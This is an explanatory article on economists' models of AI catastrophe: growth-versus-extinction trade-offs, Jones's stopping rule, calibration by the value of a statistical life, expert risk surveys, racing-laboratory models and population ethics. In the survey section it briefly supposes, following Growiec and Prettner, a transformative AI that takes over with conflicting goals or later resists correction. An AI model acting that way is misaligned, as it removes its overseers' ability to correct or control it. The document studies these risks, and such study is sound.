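# Economists' models of AI catastrophe: what they assume and what they conclude

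## How an economic model represents the end of humanity

Economists' models of AI catastrophe describe mathematically a choice about a technology that may make everyone much richer and may also kill everyone. They combine existing growth theory, which describes how new technology raises consumption, with the cost-benefit analysis behind health and safety rules, which puts a value on small changes in the risk of death. This allows the models to express a rise in living standards and a chance of extinction in the same units. An *existential catastrophe* in these models is human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare.

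This literature is young. Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, published a model in 2016 of new technologies that raise incomes but can also cost lives. That year, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race in which AI developers skimp on safety to finish first. Leopold Aschenbrenner extended Jones's approach to human extinction during a summer fellowship at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and announced a draft in a post, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*. The draft's abstract, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted as *Existential risk and growth* (2019), lists "powerful artificial intelligence run amok" beside nuclear war and extreme climate change. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) extends that work.

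Jones turned to AI in *The A.I. Dilemma* (November 2023), asking under what conditions society should continue rapid AI progress and under what conditions it should stop. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman had already studied how quickly to adopt a transformative technology when its harm may be irreversible. The newest models mostly concern the speed of AI development. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower development. The same month, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, examined whether two profit-seeking firms would ever slow down voluntarily. In November, Gan (2026) modelled three racing laboratories in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The subject remains a small part of economics. Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, complained in a lecture that the Australian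 Treasury published as *The economics of human extinction* (2026) that economists had largely neglected the risk that the whole system ends.

### Welfare, discounting and survival

A model of this kind needs a decision-maker. In *The A.I. Dilemma* it is a *social planner*, an imagined figure who makes choices for everyone with the aim of maximising expected welfare. No real government behaves like this, but economists can use the planner's choices as a benchmark to compare with what firms or states do.

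The planner measures welfare with a utility function, u(c), which converts a person's yearly consumption, c, into a level of welfare. Utility rises with consumption, but more and more slowly. The *curvature of utility*, γ, measures how quickly an extra unit of consumption loses value as people get richer. The planner also gives less weight to welfare the later it comes, using a *discount rate*, ρ. If ρ is 1 percent a year, a good year of life a century from now counts about 37 percent as much as an equally good year today.

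So far this is an ordinary growth model. The addition is a survival term. In Leigh's version it equals 1 while humanity survives and 0 after extinction: a depression dents the stream of welfare and may later be made good, whereas extinction switches the stream off. Since nobody knows the date in advance, the planner uses the probability S(t) that humanity is still alive at time t. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, write the planner's objective in this form, which in slightly changed notation is

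W = ∫ e^(−ρt) · S(t) · u(c(t)) dt,

where the integral runs from now into the indefinite future. Each moment's utility counts in proportion to how soon it comes and how likely anyone is to be there to enjoy it.

The survival probability falls with the *hazard rate*, λ, which is the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Adding up the hazard over time gives the *cumulative risk*, H. The probability of survival is exp(−H), and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−H). In Gan's example, a hazard of 1 percent a month for a year adds up to a cumulative risk of 0.12, which gives a probability of catastrophe of about 11 percent. This is slightly less than 12 percent because the catastrophe can happen in a later month only if it has not already happened. The gap is wider for larger risks. A cumulative risk of 1.39 means a 75 percent chance of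 catastrophe, and doubling it raises the chance only to about 94 percent.

If the yearly risk of extinction stays constant, extinction eventually becomes certain, however small the risk. At 1 percent a year, the expected time to extinction is 100 years. If the yearly risk falls fast enough, the cumulative risk levels off below 100 percent, and humanity has some chance of surviving indefinitely. A model's conclusions therefore depend heavily on whether the modeller assumes that the yearly risk falls, and why.

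A constant hazard also has the same effect in the formula as discounting. Suppose consumption never changes and the discount rate is 1 percent a year. Total welfare is then 100 times one year's utility. Adding a hazard of 1 percent a year lowers it to 50 times, as doubling the discount rate would.

Some models replace the hazard with a *one-time risk*, δ, the probability that a single event, such as deploying an AI, causes the catastrophe. The planner then compares two worlds and goes ahead if

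U(without AI) < (1 − δ) · U(with AI).

A model with a one-time risk is easier to solve, and in the example just given, a one-time risk of 50 percent would reduce welfare as much as the permanent hazard of 1 percent a year. But such a model leaves out the possibility of a delayed catastrophe. Growiec and Prettner disagree with Jones on this point because they think an AI that starts out with suitable goals could still become lethal years after it takes over.

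Jones's planner judges outcomes by expected welfare, so it considers a one-in-ten chance that everybody dies as bad as the certain death of a tenth of the population. Each person faces a 10 percent risk of death in both cases. Jones acknowledges that many people instinctively consider extinction worse, and that building this instinct into the model could make the planner more cautious.

### The zero point of utility and the value of a life

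A model of extinction needs a value for utility after death, which Jones sets to zero. Any other number would do, but the modeler must then choose a level of utility for the living relative to it. In most of economics, adding a constant to everyone's utility changes nothing, because the same people are alive in both of the worlds being compared. Here one of the worlds is empty, so the constant determines how much there is to lose.

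The standard utility function shows the problem. For γ above 1 it contains the term c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), which is negative at every level of consumption. Take γ = 2 and let today's average consumption equal 1. The term is then −1/c: it is −1 today and −0.01 for someone a hundred times richer. A planner who scored death at zero would prefer extinction to any amount of wealth. Jones therefore adds a positive constant, ū, so that

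u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ),

and then needs evidence on how big ū should be.

The evidence comes from the *value of a statistical life*, which is the amount people will pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of the cut. If people will pay $10,000 to remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying, the value of a statistical life is $10 million, which is about the figure American agencies use when they write safety rules. Jones applies this figure to a 40-year-old with 40 more years to live, which makes a year of life worth about $250,000, or about six times the annual consumption per person of around $40,000.

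In the model this ratio is the *value of a year of life*:

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) · c).

Here u′(c) is the utility of a little extra consumption. Dividing by it converts welfare into consumption, and dividing again by c expresses the result in years of consumption. For γ = 2, v at today's consumption equals ū − 1, so a value of six requires ū = 7. Jones calculates ū in the same way for each γ.

The figure of six years of consumption for each year of life is rounded. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) puts annual consumption per person at $56,000 and values a 40-year-old's remaining life at about 180 years of consumption, or four and a half for each year if spread over 40 years. A lower value makes the planner more willing to gamble.

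The value of a statistical life is inferred from people's decisions about tiny risks to themselves, but the models apply it to risks of several percent that fall on everyone at once. This deserves more suspicion than the rounding in the calibration. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, a strangely large sum that exceeds a year's GDP per head. Jones replies that the payment protects decades of remaining life, so comparing it with a single year's income is misleading. The arithmetic is fair, but it does not show that people would pay that much.

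The $10 million also fixes the utility function at only one point, today's consumption. The model's implications for people ten or fifty times richer depend on γ, and the extinction risk that Jones's planner will accept varies several-fold with γ.

### Where the probabilities come from

AI has never caused an extinction, so modellers have no past cases from which to estimate λ or δ, and they are mostly open about this. In *The A.I. Dilemma* Jones tried hazards of 1 and 2 percent a year and called them "completely made up". Gan took a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and reran the model at 25 percent. To avoid assuming a risk, Jones also solves for the highest risk the planner would accept, as do Growiec and Prettner. Readers still have to judge whether the true risk is above or below that level.

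Economists usually take the probability of AI catastrophe from a survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Each respondent received one of three wordings of a question about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording, and between 41 and 51 percent of respondents put the chance above 10 percent.

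The sample is more reliable than critics have supposed. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace explains that 15 percent of the researchers they contacted took part, that the invitation did not mention risk, and that respondents who had given the subject little or no thought also had a median of 5 percent. Grace still treats the answers as rough estimates, and an inconsistency in them supports that caution. Answers were highest when the question asked about catastrophe through human inability to control AI. That is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so consistent respondents should have given it a lower number than the general question.

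Other groups answer very differently. Grace and colleagues cite an earlier study in which superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, gave a median estimate of 0.38 percent for the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, while AI experts gave 3 percent. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that the AI experts least familiar with safety concepts were also the least worried. Learning about safety could make experts more worried, or worried experts could be more likely to learn about it.

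Newer surveys do not supply a better input. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024 but had not released the results by October 2025. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a panel of 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10 percent chance of catastrophe by 2030. Catastrophe there means something like a million deaths or $100 billion of losses, which leaves the survival term at 1. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put Grace's question to 241 language models and got a median of 10 percent. Since such models learn from human writing, their agreement adds little independent evidence. The standard input remains a set of opinions from 2023, before most of the AI systems now in use existed.

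Even a perfect survey would not measure quite the risk the models need. Respondents presumably allowed for the precautions they expected the world to take, whereas the model in Jones (2025) requires the risk in a world that spends nothing on safety. Jones cites the survey medians but uses a deliberately cautious baseline of 1 percent. The choice of average also matters. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 16.2 percent to the general question and a median of 5 percent. Because expected welfare falls linearly as δ rises, a planner who gave every respondent equal weight would use the mean, which is more than three times the median.

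Growiec and Prettner calculate the probability of doom by multiplying the chances that transformative AI (AI able to do nearly all economically valuable work) arrives, that it takes over, and that its goals then conflict with human welfare. They add the chance that its goals are sound at first but later go wrong and resist correction. With every step at 50 percent, the total is 19 percent. If transformative AI is instead certain to arrive but has only a 30 percent chance of taking over, their second set of guesses gives 20 percent. The totals are nearly equal, but in the first case there is a 50 percent chance that transformative AI does not arrive and little changes, while in the second people most likely keep control and get faster growth. The probability of doom alone is therefore not enough to judge how good the gamble is. Growiec and Prettner know of no expert estimates for the separate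 steps and offer their own numbers only as illustrations.

### The main models

Models of competition keep the survival term but have no social planner. In Fudenberg and Koh's game, each firm maximises its discounted profits, weighted by the probability that no disaster has yet occurred. Disaster matters to the firm only because its profits stop, so the firm ignores everyone else's losses and its objective doesn't require a value of a statistical life. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, in *The AGI race and existential risk* (2026), likewise study developers who face a trade-off between finishing first and safety.

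| Model | Who chooses | What they choose | Where the risk comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones (2023) | Social planner | How long to run advanced AI, or whether to adopt it | A constant hazard during use, or a one-time risk at adoption |
| Jones (2025) | A representative person | Share of income to spend on safety | A one-time risk that spending reduces |
| Growiec and Prettner | Social planner | Whether to accept transformative AI, and what to pay to remove the risk | AI that takes over with the wrong goals, at once or later |
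| Trammell and Aschenbrenner | Social planner | Pace of technology and spending on safety | Technology that already exists, and the development of more |
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Social planner | How quickly to adopt a new technology | Irreversible harm from its use |
| Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman | Competing AI teams | How much safety to give up for speed, once and for all | Skimping on safety in order to win |
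| Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn | Competing developers | How to divide resources between speed and safety, once and for all | Resources that go to speed at the expense of safety |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Two profit-maximising firms | Speed of development at every moment | AI capabilities that run ahead of safety |
| Gan | Racing laboratories, three in the main case | Share of computing power for making AI more capable | Having a powerful AI in use, and training a stronger one |

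## How much extinction risk higher consumption is worth

In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024, the journal version of the 2023 working paper) asks how large a chance of extinction a society should accept in order to get richer. In the simplest model, the only decision is how long to run an advanced AI. While the AI runs, consumption per person grows at a rate g and humanity faces an extinction hazard λ. When it stops, the growth and the hazard end, and consumption stays at the level it has reached.

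### The stopping rule

After T years of running the AI, consumption has risen from c₀ to c = c₀ · exp(gT), and humanity is still alive with probability exp(−λT). Jones also lets all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, so that survivors have the higher consumption from the start and keep it forever. For a population of N, expected welfare is

exp(−λT) · (N/ρ) · u(c).

Running the AI a little longer lowers the chance of survival, at a cost proportional to λ · u(c). It also raises consumption, which brings a gain proportional to g · c · u′(c). The planner should continue while the gain is larger. Dividing both terms by c · u′(c) gives the stopping rule: run the AI until

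v(c) = g/λ,

where v(c) is the value of a year of life in years of consumption. The size of the population and the discount rate scale the gain and the loss equally, so neither affects the answer, as Markus’ Academy, a Princeton lecture series, pointed out in its summary of a talk Jones gave in May 2023.

Jones sets g, the growth rate with AI, at 10 percent a year, a generous assumption given that American growth has averaged about 2 percent for 150 years. The value of a year of life, v, is 6 years of consumption today. If the extinction risk is 1 percent a year, another year of AI brings an expected loss of 1 percent of 6, or 0.06 years of consumption for each year of life at stake. The gain is 0.10, so the AI is worth starting. As people get richer, v rises, and the planner stops the AI when v reaches 10.

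How soon that happens depends on the curvature of utility, γ. At γ = 1, utility is logarithmic, and v(c) = 6 + log c if today's consumption is set to 1. For v(c) to reach 10, log c must rise by 4, so consumption must grow 55-fold. That takes 40 years and brings a cumulative risk of 0.4, or a one-in-three chance of extinction. For comparison, American GDP per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870.

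At γ = 2 the formula is v(c) = 7c − 1. Setting this equal to 10 gives c = 11/7, so consumption rises by only 57 percent. The planner runs the AI for 4.5 years, with about a 4 percent chance of extinction. At γ = 3 the planner stops after 2.4 years, with a 2 percent chance of extinction.

The 40-year run raises expected welfare by 12 percent for the planner with log utility but lowers it by 22 percent for the planner with γ = 2. For the latter, a 55-fold rise in consumption lifts utility only from 6 to 6.98, which does not make up for a one-in-three chance of extinction.

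At a hazard of 2 percent, the planners no longer disagree, and all of them stop immediately. Another year of AI brings an expected loss of 0.12 and a gain of 0.10. These figures are the same for every planner because Jones fits all the utility functions to the same value of life today. The break-even hazard is 10/6, or about 1.7 percent. The results change quickly just below that level. A planner with log utility would run the AI for 40 years at a hazard of 1 percent, for under seven years at 1.5 percent, and not at all at 1.7 percent.

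The value of life matters nearly as much. If a year of life is worth four and a half years of consumption, as the figures in Jones (2025) imply, the planner with log utility runs the AI for 55 years at a hazard of 1 percent and still runs it for five years at 2 percent. Nobody knows the hazard to within a percentage point, so the rule is more useful than the durations.

### Why infinite consumption is worth so little

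When γ is above 1, utility has a ceiling of ū. As consumption rises, the negative term c^(1−γ)/(1−γ) shrinks towards zero, so utility approaches ū. An average American today has a utility of 6, and the ceiling is 7 at γ = 2 and 6.5 at γ = 3. Log utility has no ceiling, because each doubling of consumption adds the same amount.

Jones tests the importance of the ceiling with a *singularity*, an extreme case in which AI makes consumption infinite immediately. Here the planner faces a one-time risk, δ, and either adopts the AI for good or never does. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year. The highest acceptable risk is

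δ* = 1 − U(without AI)/U(with AI).

The case of γ = 2 is easy to work out by hand. Jones's planner discounts each person's future at 2 percent a year, half of it for the ordinary risk of dying. Living at the ceiling forever is worth 7/0.02, or 350. Without AI, people fall short of the ceiling by 1/c, and this gap shrinks by 2 percent a year, so it lowers welfare by 1/(0.02 + 0.02), or 25, to 325. With 10 percent growth, the loss is only 1/(0.02 + 0.10), or about 8, and welfare is about 342. A singularity closes the gap at once, so welfare is the full 350. The planner will accept at most a 4.9 percent risk of extinction for 10 percent growth and a 7.1 percent risk for infinite consumption.

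| Curvature of utility (γ) | Highest acceptable one-time risk for 10 percent growth | Highest acceptable one-time risk for a singularity |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 17% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% |

Jones reports the figures for γ = 1.01, 2 and 3; those for 1.5 come from applying the same formula. All of them hold ordinary mortality fixed, and they would be much higher if AI also lengthened lives. Someone who took the AI researchers' median answers of 5 and 10 percent literally would accept the gamble on 10 percent growth if γ were near 1. At γ = 1.5, a 10 percent risk would be close to break-even. At γ = 2, they would narrowly reject the gamble even at a 5 percent risk.

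In an interview for the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, Jones said that 10 percent growth would be just as good as a singularity, though at γ = 2 it brings roughly two-thirds of the gain. Faster growth adds little. Growiec and Prettner think that after full automation, output could grow nearly as fast as computing hardware, which they put at 20 to 30 percent a year. At 30 percent growth, the highest acceptable risk in Jones's model rises only from 4.9 to 6.3 percent. In Growiec and Prettner's own model, the acceptable risk is also very low when γ is above 1 and much higher when it is 1 or lower.

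If γ is 1 or less, a singularity is worth any risk short of certain extinction, because infinite consumption brings infinite utility. Jones finds this unappealing and takes it as a reason to prefer values above 1.

But the ceiling on utility may rise. In *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, Philip Trammell imagines a society whose only consumer good is horses. He argues that its economists would also find a ceiling on utility, yet a middle-class American today seems better off than anyone could be with unlimited horses and nothing else. New kinds of products can raise the ceiling, and an advanced AI might invent them.

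Jones has since taken up the idea. Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, try to measure how much better life has become without assuming a fixed utility function. The value of a statistical life equals a person's remaining lifetime utility divided by the utility of an extra dollar. They infer how fast the utility of an extra dollar changes from interest rates, which gives

growth of lifetime utility = growth of the value of a statistical life + ρ − interest rate.

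For the United States since 1940, the terms are about 6.0, 1 and 4.7 percent a year, so lifetime utility has grown by 2.3 percent a year and is now about seven times as high. Another way of estimating the value of life gives a fivefold rise. Applying a fixed, bounded utility function to the growth of consumption gives only a doubling. Trammell and Jones suggest that new and better goods raised the upper bound on utility.

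This could overturn the cautious results. If a singularity also doubled the ceiling at γ = 2, and the ceiling did not change without AI, the highest acceptable risk would rise from 7 to 54 percent. But the evidence is fragile, because with an interest rate four percentage points above the Treasury bill rate, lifetime utility falls by more than half over the period. Even in their preferred version, Trammell and Jones find that lifetime utility fell by 0.5 percent a year between 1980 and 2024. The personal computer, the internet and the smartphone all arrived in those decades, so either they benefited people much less than the argument requires or the method fails to capture their benefits.

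New products also make g a poor measure of AI's benefits. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, gives the example of an economy that produces only food, and whose output grows by 5 percent a year. Then somebody invents the string quartet, the supply of which grows by only 1 percent a year. People are better off, but as they spend more of their income on music, measured growth falls towards 1 percent. An AI that produced ten times as much of every existing product could raise GDP far more than one that invented new products, even if it benefited people less.

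### Evidence on the curvature of utility

Much depends on the value of γ. In *Relative Risk Aversion*, Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2025) collected 1,021 estimates from 92 studies that infer γ from how consumption moves with the returns on assets. They found that journals tend to publish the higher estimates, and that economists tend to choose even higher values for their models. After correcting for publication bias, they put the average at about 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance.

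That range runs from the planner who accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction to planners more cautious than any in Jones's table. Growiec and Prettner call their baseline level of risk aversion realistic and treat utility without a ceiling as counterfactual. That is too confident, because the corrected average estimate of risk aversion in economics is about 1.

Trammell offers one explanation for the conflicting estimates. People who choose bonds over stocks give up a lot of return for safety, as if γ were high. But they also save for a future in which they expect to be richer, as if γ were low. Saving can make sense even with a high γ if people expect new products to spend the money on. Suppose the interest rate exceeds the discount rate by two percentage points and consumption grows by 2 percent a year. The usual formula divides the first by the second and gives γ = 1. But if the range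 of products grows by 1 percent a year, consumption per product grows by only 1 percent, and the true γ is 2. On this account, utility from today's goods is sharply bounded, which favours caution about an AI that would only make more of them.

The value of a statistical life provides another test. In Jones's model, a 1 percent rise in consumption increases this value by γ + 1/v percent, which today is about γ + 0.17. At γ = 2, the increase should be about 2.2 percent. Trammell and Jones cite reviews of the evidence that put the increase between 0.7 and 1.5 percent, which implies a γ of roughly 0.5 to 1.3. Hammitt and Robinson (2011) report in *The Income Elasticity of the Value per Statistical Life* that American regulators assume even less, typically raising the value by 0.4 to 0.6 percent for each 1 percent rise in income over time.

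The regulators' figure cannot hold across large differences in income. At 0.5 percent, the value of a statistical life for somebody who consumes $400 a year, a hundredth of the American average, would be $1 million, or 2,500 years of consumption. But even the higher estimates are well below what γ = 2 requires. The evidence about the value of life, which is the starting point for Jones's calibration, therefore favours the models in which more risk is acceptable.

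Extrapolating from that evidence leads to an absurd result. If γ is below 0.9, v never reaches 10 however rich people become, so at a hazard of 1 percent and growth of 10 percent, the planner would never switch the AI off, and extinction would eventually be certain. All the available estimates come from modest differences in wealth or risk, and none covers a 55-fold rise in consumption. A γ of 2 or 3 is defensible, but mainly because lower values lead to conclusions few people could accept, so the caution of these models is partly an assumption.

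### Why the rich and the poor should disagree

Under the same utility function, people with different incomes would accept different levels of risk. At γ = 2, someone with half the average American consumption has a v of 2.5 and would accept a hazard of up to 4 percent a year for 10 percent growth, while someone with twice the average has a v of 13 and would accept no more than 0.8 percent.

If AI carries a 1 percent risk of extinction each year, everyone in the model wants to stop AI once their own consumption reaches 11/7 of today's average, or about $63,000 a year. A person who starts at $20,000 reaches that level in eleven years, over which the risk of extinction totals 11 percent. A person who already consumes more than $63,000 does not want to take the risk at all. Because extinction would kill them both, they cannot each choose how much risk to take.

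Jones told SIEPR that poor countries may therefore be more willing than rich ones to take the risk. He also worried that entrepreneurs who design AI systems may tolerate more risk than the average person. Their wealth should make them cautious, so his worry holds only if γ is low. With log utility, someone who consumes 50 times the American average has a v of 9.9 and would still narrowly favour running the AI at a hazard of 1 percent. At γ = 2, the same person has a v of 349.

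The direction of this effect is more believable than its size. Jones fits the utility function to average Americans, and it breaks down for people who are much poorer. At γ = 2, v is negative below a seventh of average consumption, about $5,700 a year, which would mean that people living on less are better off dead. At γ = 3, the threshold is about $11,000. A large part of humanity lives on less than this and plainly prefers to live. Log utility lowers the threshold to about $100 a year, which is another point in its favour.

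The model also assumes the same 10 percent growth for everyone. If the owners of AI companies captured most of the gains and an average American's consumption grew by only 2 percent a year, that American should accept a hazard of no more than 0.33 percent. Similarly, poor people have the most to gain from taking the risk only if their own consumption grows.

### The assumptions behind the gamble

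In the stopping model, switching off the AI ends all growth. Tom Houlden (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, a commentary on Jones's paper, let consumption grow by 2 percent a year without AI and spread both growth and risk over time. With γ just above 1, the optimal time to keep the AI running fell from 37 years to 15. With γ = 2, the AI is no longer worth running at a hazard of 1 percent. A year of AI now adds only eight percentage points to consumption. Using the welfare figures above, that is a gain of 0.08 × 25 = 2, while a 1 percent chance of losing 325 is an expected loss of 3.25. Houlden found that ordinary growth matters much less if AI brings growth of 30 percent.

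A similar problem arises if some kinds of AI are safer than others, because the stopping rule should count only the growth that the dangerous AI adds. Jones assumes that the benefits and the danger come together, reasonably arguing that an AI able to transform the economy is also the kind most likely to be lethal. But if safer systems could supply half of the 10 percent growth, g/λ at a hazard of 1 percent would be 5, which is below today's v of 6. A planner in the simple model would then use only the safer systems, whatever the value of γ.

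The rule also assumes that somebody can switch the AI off and that the hazard then falls to zero, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner dispute.

Jones acknowledges that his paper leaves out safety research. If waiting makes AI safer, it may be best to delay, and he suggests that his calculations apply once the risk can fall no further. If the risk is below the cutoff in the table, adopting AI is better than never adopting it, but adopting it later could be better still. Jones told SIEPR that his results are neither predictions nor prescriptions, and that any investment in reducing the risk is very valuable.

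Jones's planner treats a 10 percent chance of extinction like the certain death of 10 percent of people. Each person faces the same danger in both cases, but extinction would also prevent all future births. The expected losses are still equal because Jones's model has a constant birth rate, so if a tenth of the population dies, every later generation is a tenth smaller too. Real populations, however, have often recovered from wars and plagues. If survivors eventually restored the population to its old path, the deaths would reduce the number of people alive for some decades, whereas extinction would prevent every later generation. A planner who values those generations should therefore accept less risk than Jones's table shows.

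A planner might also care about extinction for its own sake. Suppose welfare rises with the square root of the number of people alive, so that losing the last million people is worse than losing a million out of billions. A 10 percent chance of extinction is then as bad as the certain death of 19 percent of the population. Jones does not estimate how much such a preference would lower the acceptable risk.

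## Longer lives, future generations and the discount rate

In Jones's model of a one-time risk, the planner discounts the future at 2 percent a year. That figure combines impatience, the chance of dying from ordinary causes, and the weight the planner gives to people not yet born. Jones writes the effective discount rate as

ρ − b + m,

where ρ is impatience, b is the birth rate and m is the yearly death rate. Ordinary deaths leave fewer of today's people to enjoy any later year, so m raises the rate. Births add new people, and because the planner adds up the welfare of everyone alive at each date, b lowers it.

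Jones sets m at 1 percent and ρ − b at 1 percent, without choosing ρ and b separately. His baseline therefore fits two different planners. The first counts only the people now alive, so b drops out, and has an impatience of 1 percent a year. The second also counts everyone who will ever be born, in a population that a 1 percent birth rate keeps stable, and has an impatience of 2 percent a year. Both accept the same risks, and their choices differ only if they become more patient.

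### What longer lives are worth

An AI that could speed up growth fivefold might also cure cancer and heart disease. Jones supposes it halves the death rate, from 1 to 0.5 percent a year. The highest acceptable one-time risk for 10 percent growth then rises from 4.9 to 29 percent at γ = 2, and from 1.9 to 26.5 percent at γ = 3. Near log utility, it rises from 35 to 57 percent.

Jones explains that longer life and extinction are "in the same units". Extra consumption is worth less and less as people get richer, but an extra year of life is worth a full year's utility. For an individual, only the sum of the risks of dying from disease and from catastrophe matters. Someone with a 1 percent yearly risk from disease alone has the same prospects as someone with a 0.5 percent yearly risk from each.

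At γ = 2, most of the change comes from longevity. Welfare without AI is still 325. Halving the death rate lowers the effective discount rate from 2 to 1.5 percent, which raises the value of life at the ceiling of utility from 350 to 7/0.015, or 467. Subtracting 9 for the years before people get close to the ceiling leaves 458, so the planner would accept a risk of up to 1 − 325/458, or 29 percent. If AI halved the death rate but did nothing for growth, the planner would still accept a 26 percent risk.

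These figures depend on a very large medical advance. In the model, the chance of dying is the same at every age, so halving it doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. In reality, an adult's chance of dying doubles roughly every eight years, so halving it at every age would add only about eight years of life. Jones's result would require AI to do something closer to stopping ageing. Even so, cutting the model's death rate by just a tenth raises the acceptable risk at γ = 2 from 4.9 to 9.7 percent.

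Jones also compares an immediate halving of death rates with a world in which they never improve. If ordinary medicine would halve them 50 years later anyway, the acceptable risk falls from 29 to about 20 percent.

### Why patience can favour the gamble

If lifespans do not change, a more patient planner is more careful about extinction. When Jones lowers ρ − b from 1 percent to −0.45 percent, the effective discount rate falls from 2 to 0.55 percent, and the highest acceptable risk for a singularity at γ = 2 falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent.

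Ordinary growth of 2 percent a year eventually brings people close to the ceiling anyway, so a singularity only gets them there sooner. With a stable population and no discounting, skipping the wait is worth about seven years of life at the ceiling, however long humanity lasts. The planner should therefore accept a risk of about 0.7 percent if humanity would otherwise survive for a thousand years, and about 1 in 140,000 if it would survive for a million. The acceptable risk approaches zero as that period grows without limit.

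Longer lives reverse this result. With the death rate halved, the more patient planner accepts a 91 percent risk of extinction in exchange for a singularity, compared with 30 percent for the baseline planner. Halving the death rate lowers the effective discount rate by half a percentage point for both planners. The baseline planner's rate falls from 2 to 1.5 percent, which makes a constant stream of welfare worth a third more. The more patient planner's rate falls from 0.55 to 0.05 percent, which makes the same stream worth eleven times as much.

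This extreme result depends on population growth. A negative ρ − b means that the birth rate exceeds the rate of impatience. If the birth rate is 1 percent, then impatience is 0.55 percent and the population is stable without AI. With AI, births exceed deaths by 0.5 percent a year forever, so the population doubles every 140 years. Most of the welfare that the planner risks extinction to gain belongs to people who would not otherwise exist. In 5,000 years, growth at this rate would multiply the population about 70 billion times, so it could not continue for long on Earth.

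Jones anticipates this objection and gives an example without perpetual growth. Suppose N people are born each year, each lives for LE years, and the planner does not discount at all. Welfare in a typical year is

W = (1 − δ) · N · LE · u(c).

Doubling the lifespan doubles W, so the planner accepts a risk of up to 50 percent. The population no longer grows without limit but is still twice as large as before.

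This example assumes total utilitarianism, which values an outcome by adding up the welfare of everyone who ever lives, so a second century of life for one person is as good as a first century for someone new. The same planner would take the same 50 percent gamble to double the number of births with lifespans unchanged. If a lack of space or resources halved births as lifespans doubled, N · LE would not change, and the planner would accept no risk for longer lives.

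Discounting has a less clear effect when the danger builds up over time. In one scenario that Growiec and Prettner consider, the extinction hazard rises with consumption. A higher discount rate then gives less weight to both the later danger and the later gains from growth.

### Counting the living or counting everyone

On a *person-affecting* view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody. Never being born isn't worse for anybody, so extinction is bad only because the people it kills lose the rest of their lives. They would all have died eventually, so a technology that might give them much longer lives can justify a large risk of extinction. Nick Bostrom starts from this view in a model of when to launch advanced AI.

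The total view instead holds that a good life adds value no matter who lives it or when it begins. On this view, the loss from extinction also includes the welfare of every later generation.

The table gives the highest acceptable one-time risk for 10 percent growth at γ = 2. The first row is Jones's baseline, and the others apply his formula to different assumptions about who counts.

| Whose welfare counts | Impatience | Lifespans unchanged | Death rate halved |
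|---|---|---|---|
| People now alive | 1% | 4.9% | 29% |
| People now alive | 0% | 3.5% | 52% |
| Everyone, if the birth rate stays the same | 0.55% | 2.4% | 91% |
| Everyone, if births fall to keep the population stable | 0.55% | 2.4% | 2.4% |

If lifespans don't change, the choice between the two views makes little difference at these rates of impatience. If AI lengthens lives, the choice matters a great deal, but the total view can justify accepting either the most risk or the least. The last two rows assume the same ethics and impatience, and differ only in what happens to births. Since a population cannot grow forever in a limited space, the last row is the better guide to how much risk a total utilitarian should accept over the very long run.

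One advantage of the person-affecting view is that it fits the evidence these models use. The value of a statistical life reflects only the choices of living people and does not measure the worth of people who do not yet exist. But many people reject the view's implication that nothing would be lost if everyone now alive happily agreed to have no more children, which would end humanity within about a century.

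### Does a dangerous world make safety more valuable?

Under the total view, the case for caution depends on the assumption that the future will be long. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad accepts the total view for the sake of argument but questions that assumption. Thorstad argues against people who believe both that extinction risk is high and that reducing it is astronomically valuable.

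In his simplest model, which he takes from the philosopher Toby Ord, every century of human existence has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then

v · (1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20 percent per century, the future is worth only four centuries. At 0.1 percent it is worth nearly a thousand.

Cutting this century's risk r by a fraction f, while leaving later risks unchanged, raises the chance of surviving the century by f · r. Survival is worth v/r, which includes this century's value v and the expected value of later centuries. The gain is the product of the two, f · v, which doesn't depend on r. Halving the risk is therefore worth half a century of human existence, whether the risk was 20 percent or 2 percent. This is because a higher risk leaves more to remove but also shortens the future that survivors can expect.

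Removing the same amount of risk is worth less in a dangerous world than in a safer one. Lowering this century's risk from 20 to 19 percent is worth a twentieth of a century, while lowering it from 2 to 1 percent is worth half a century.

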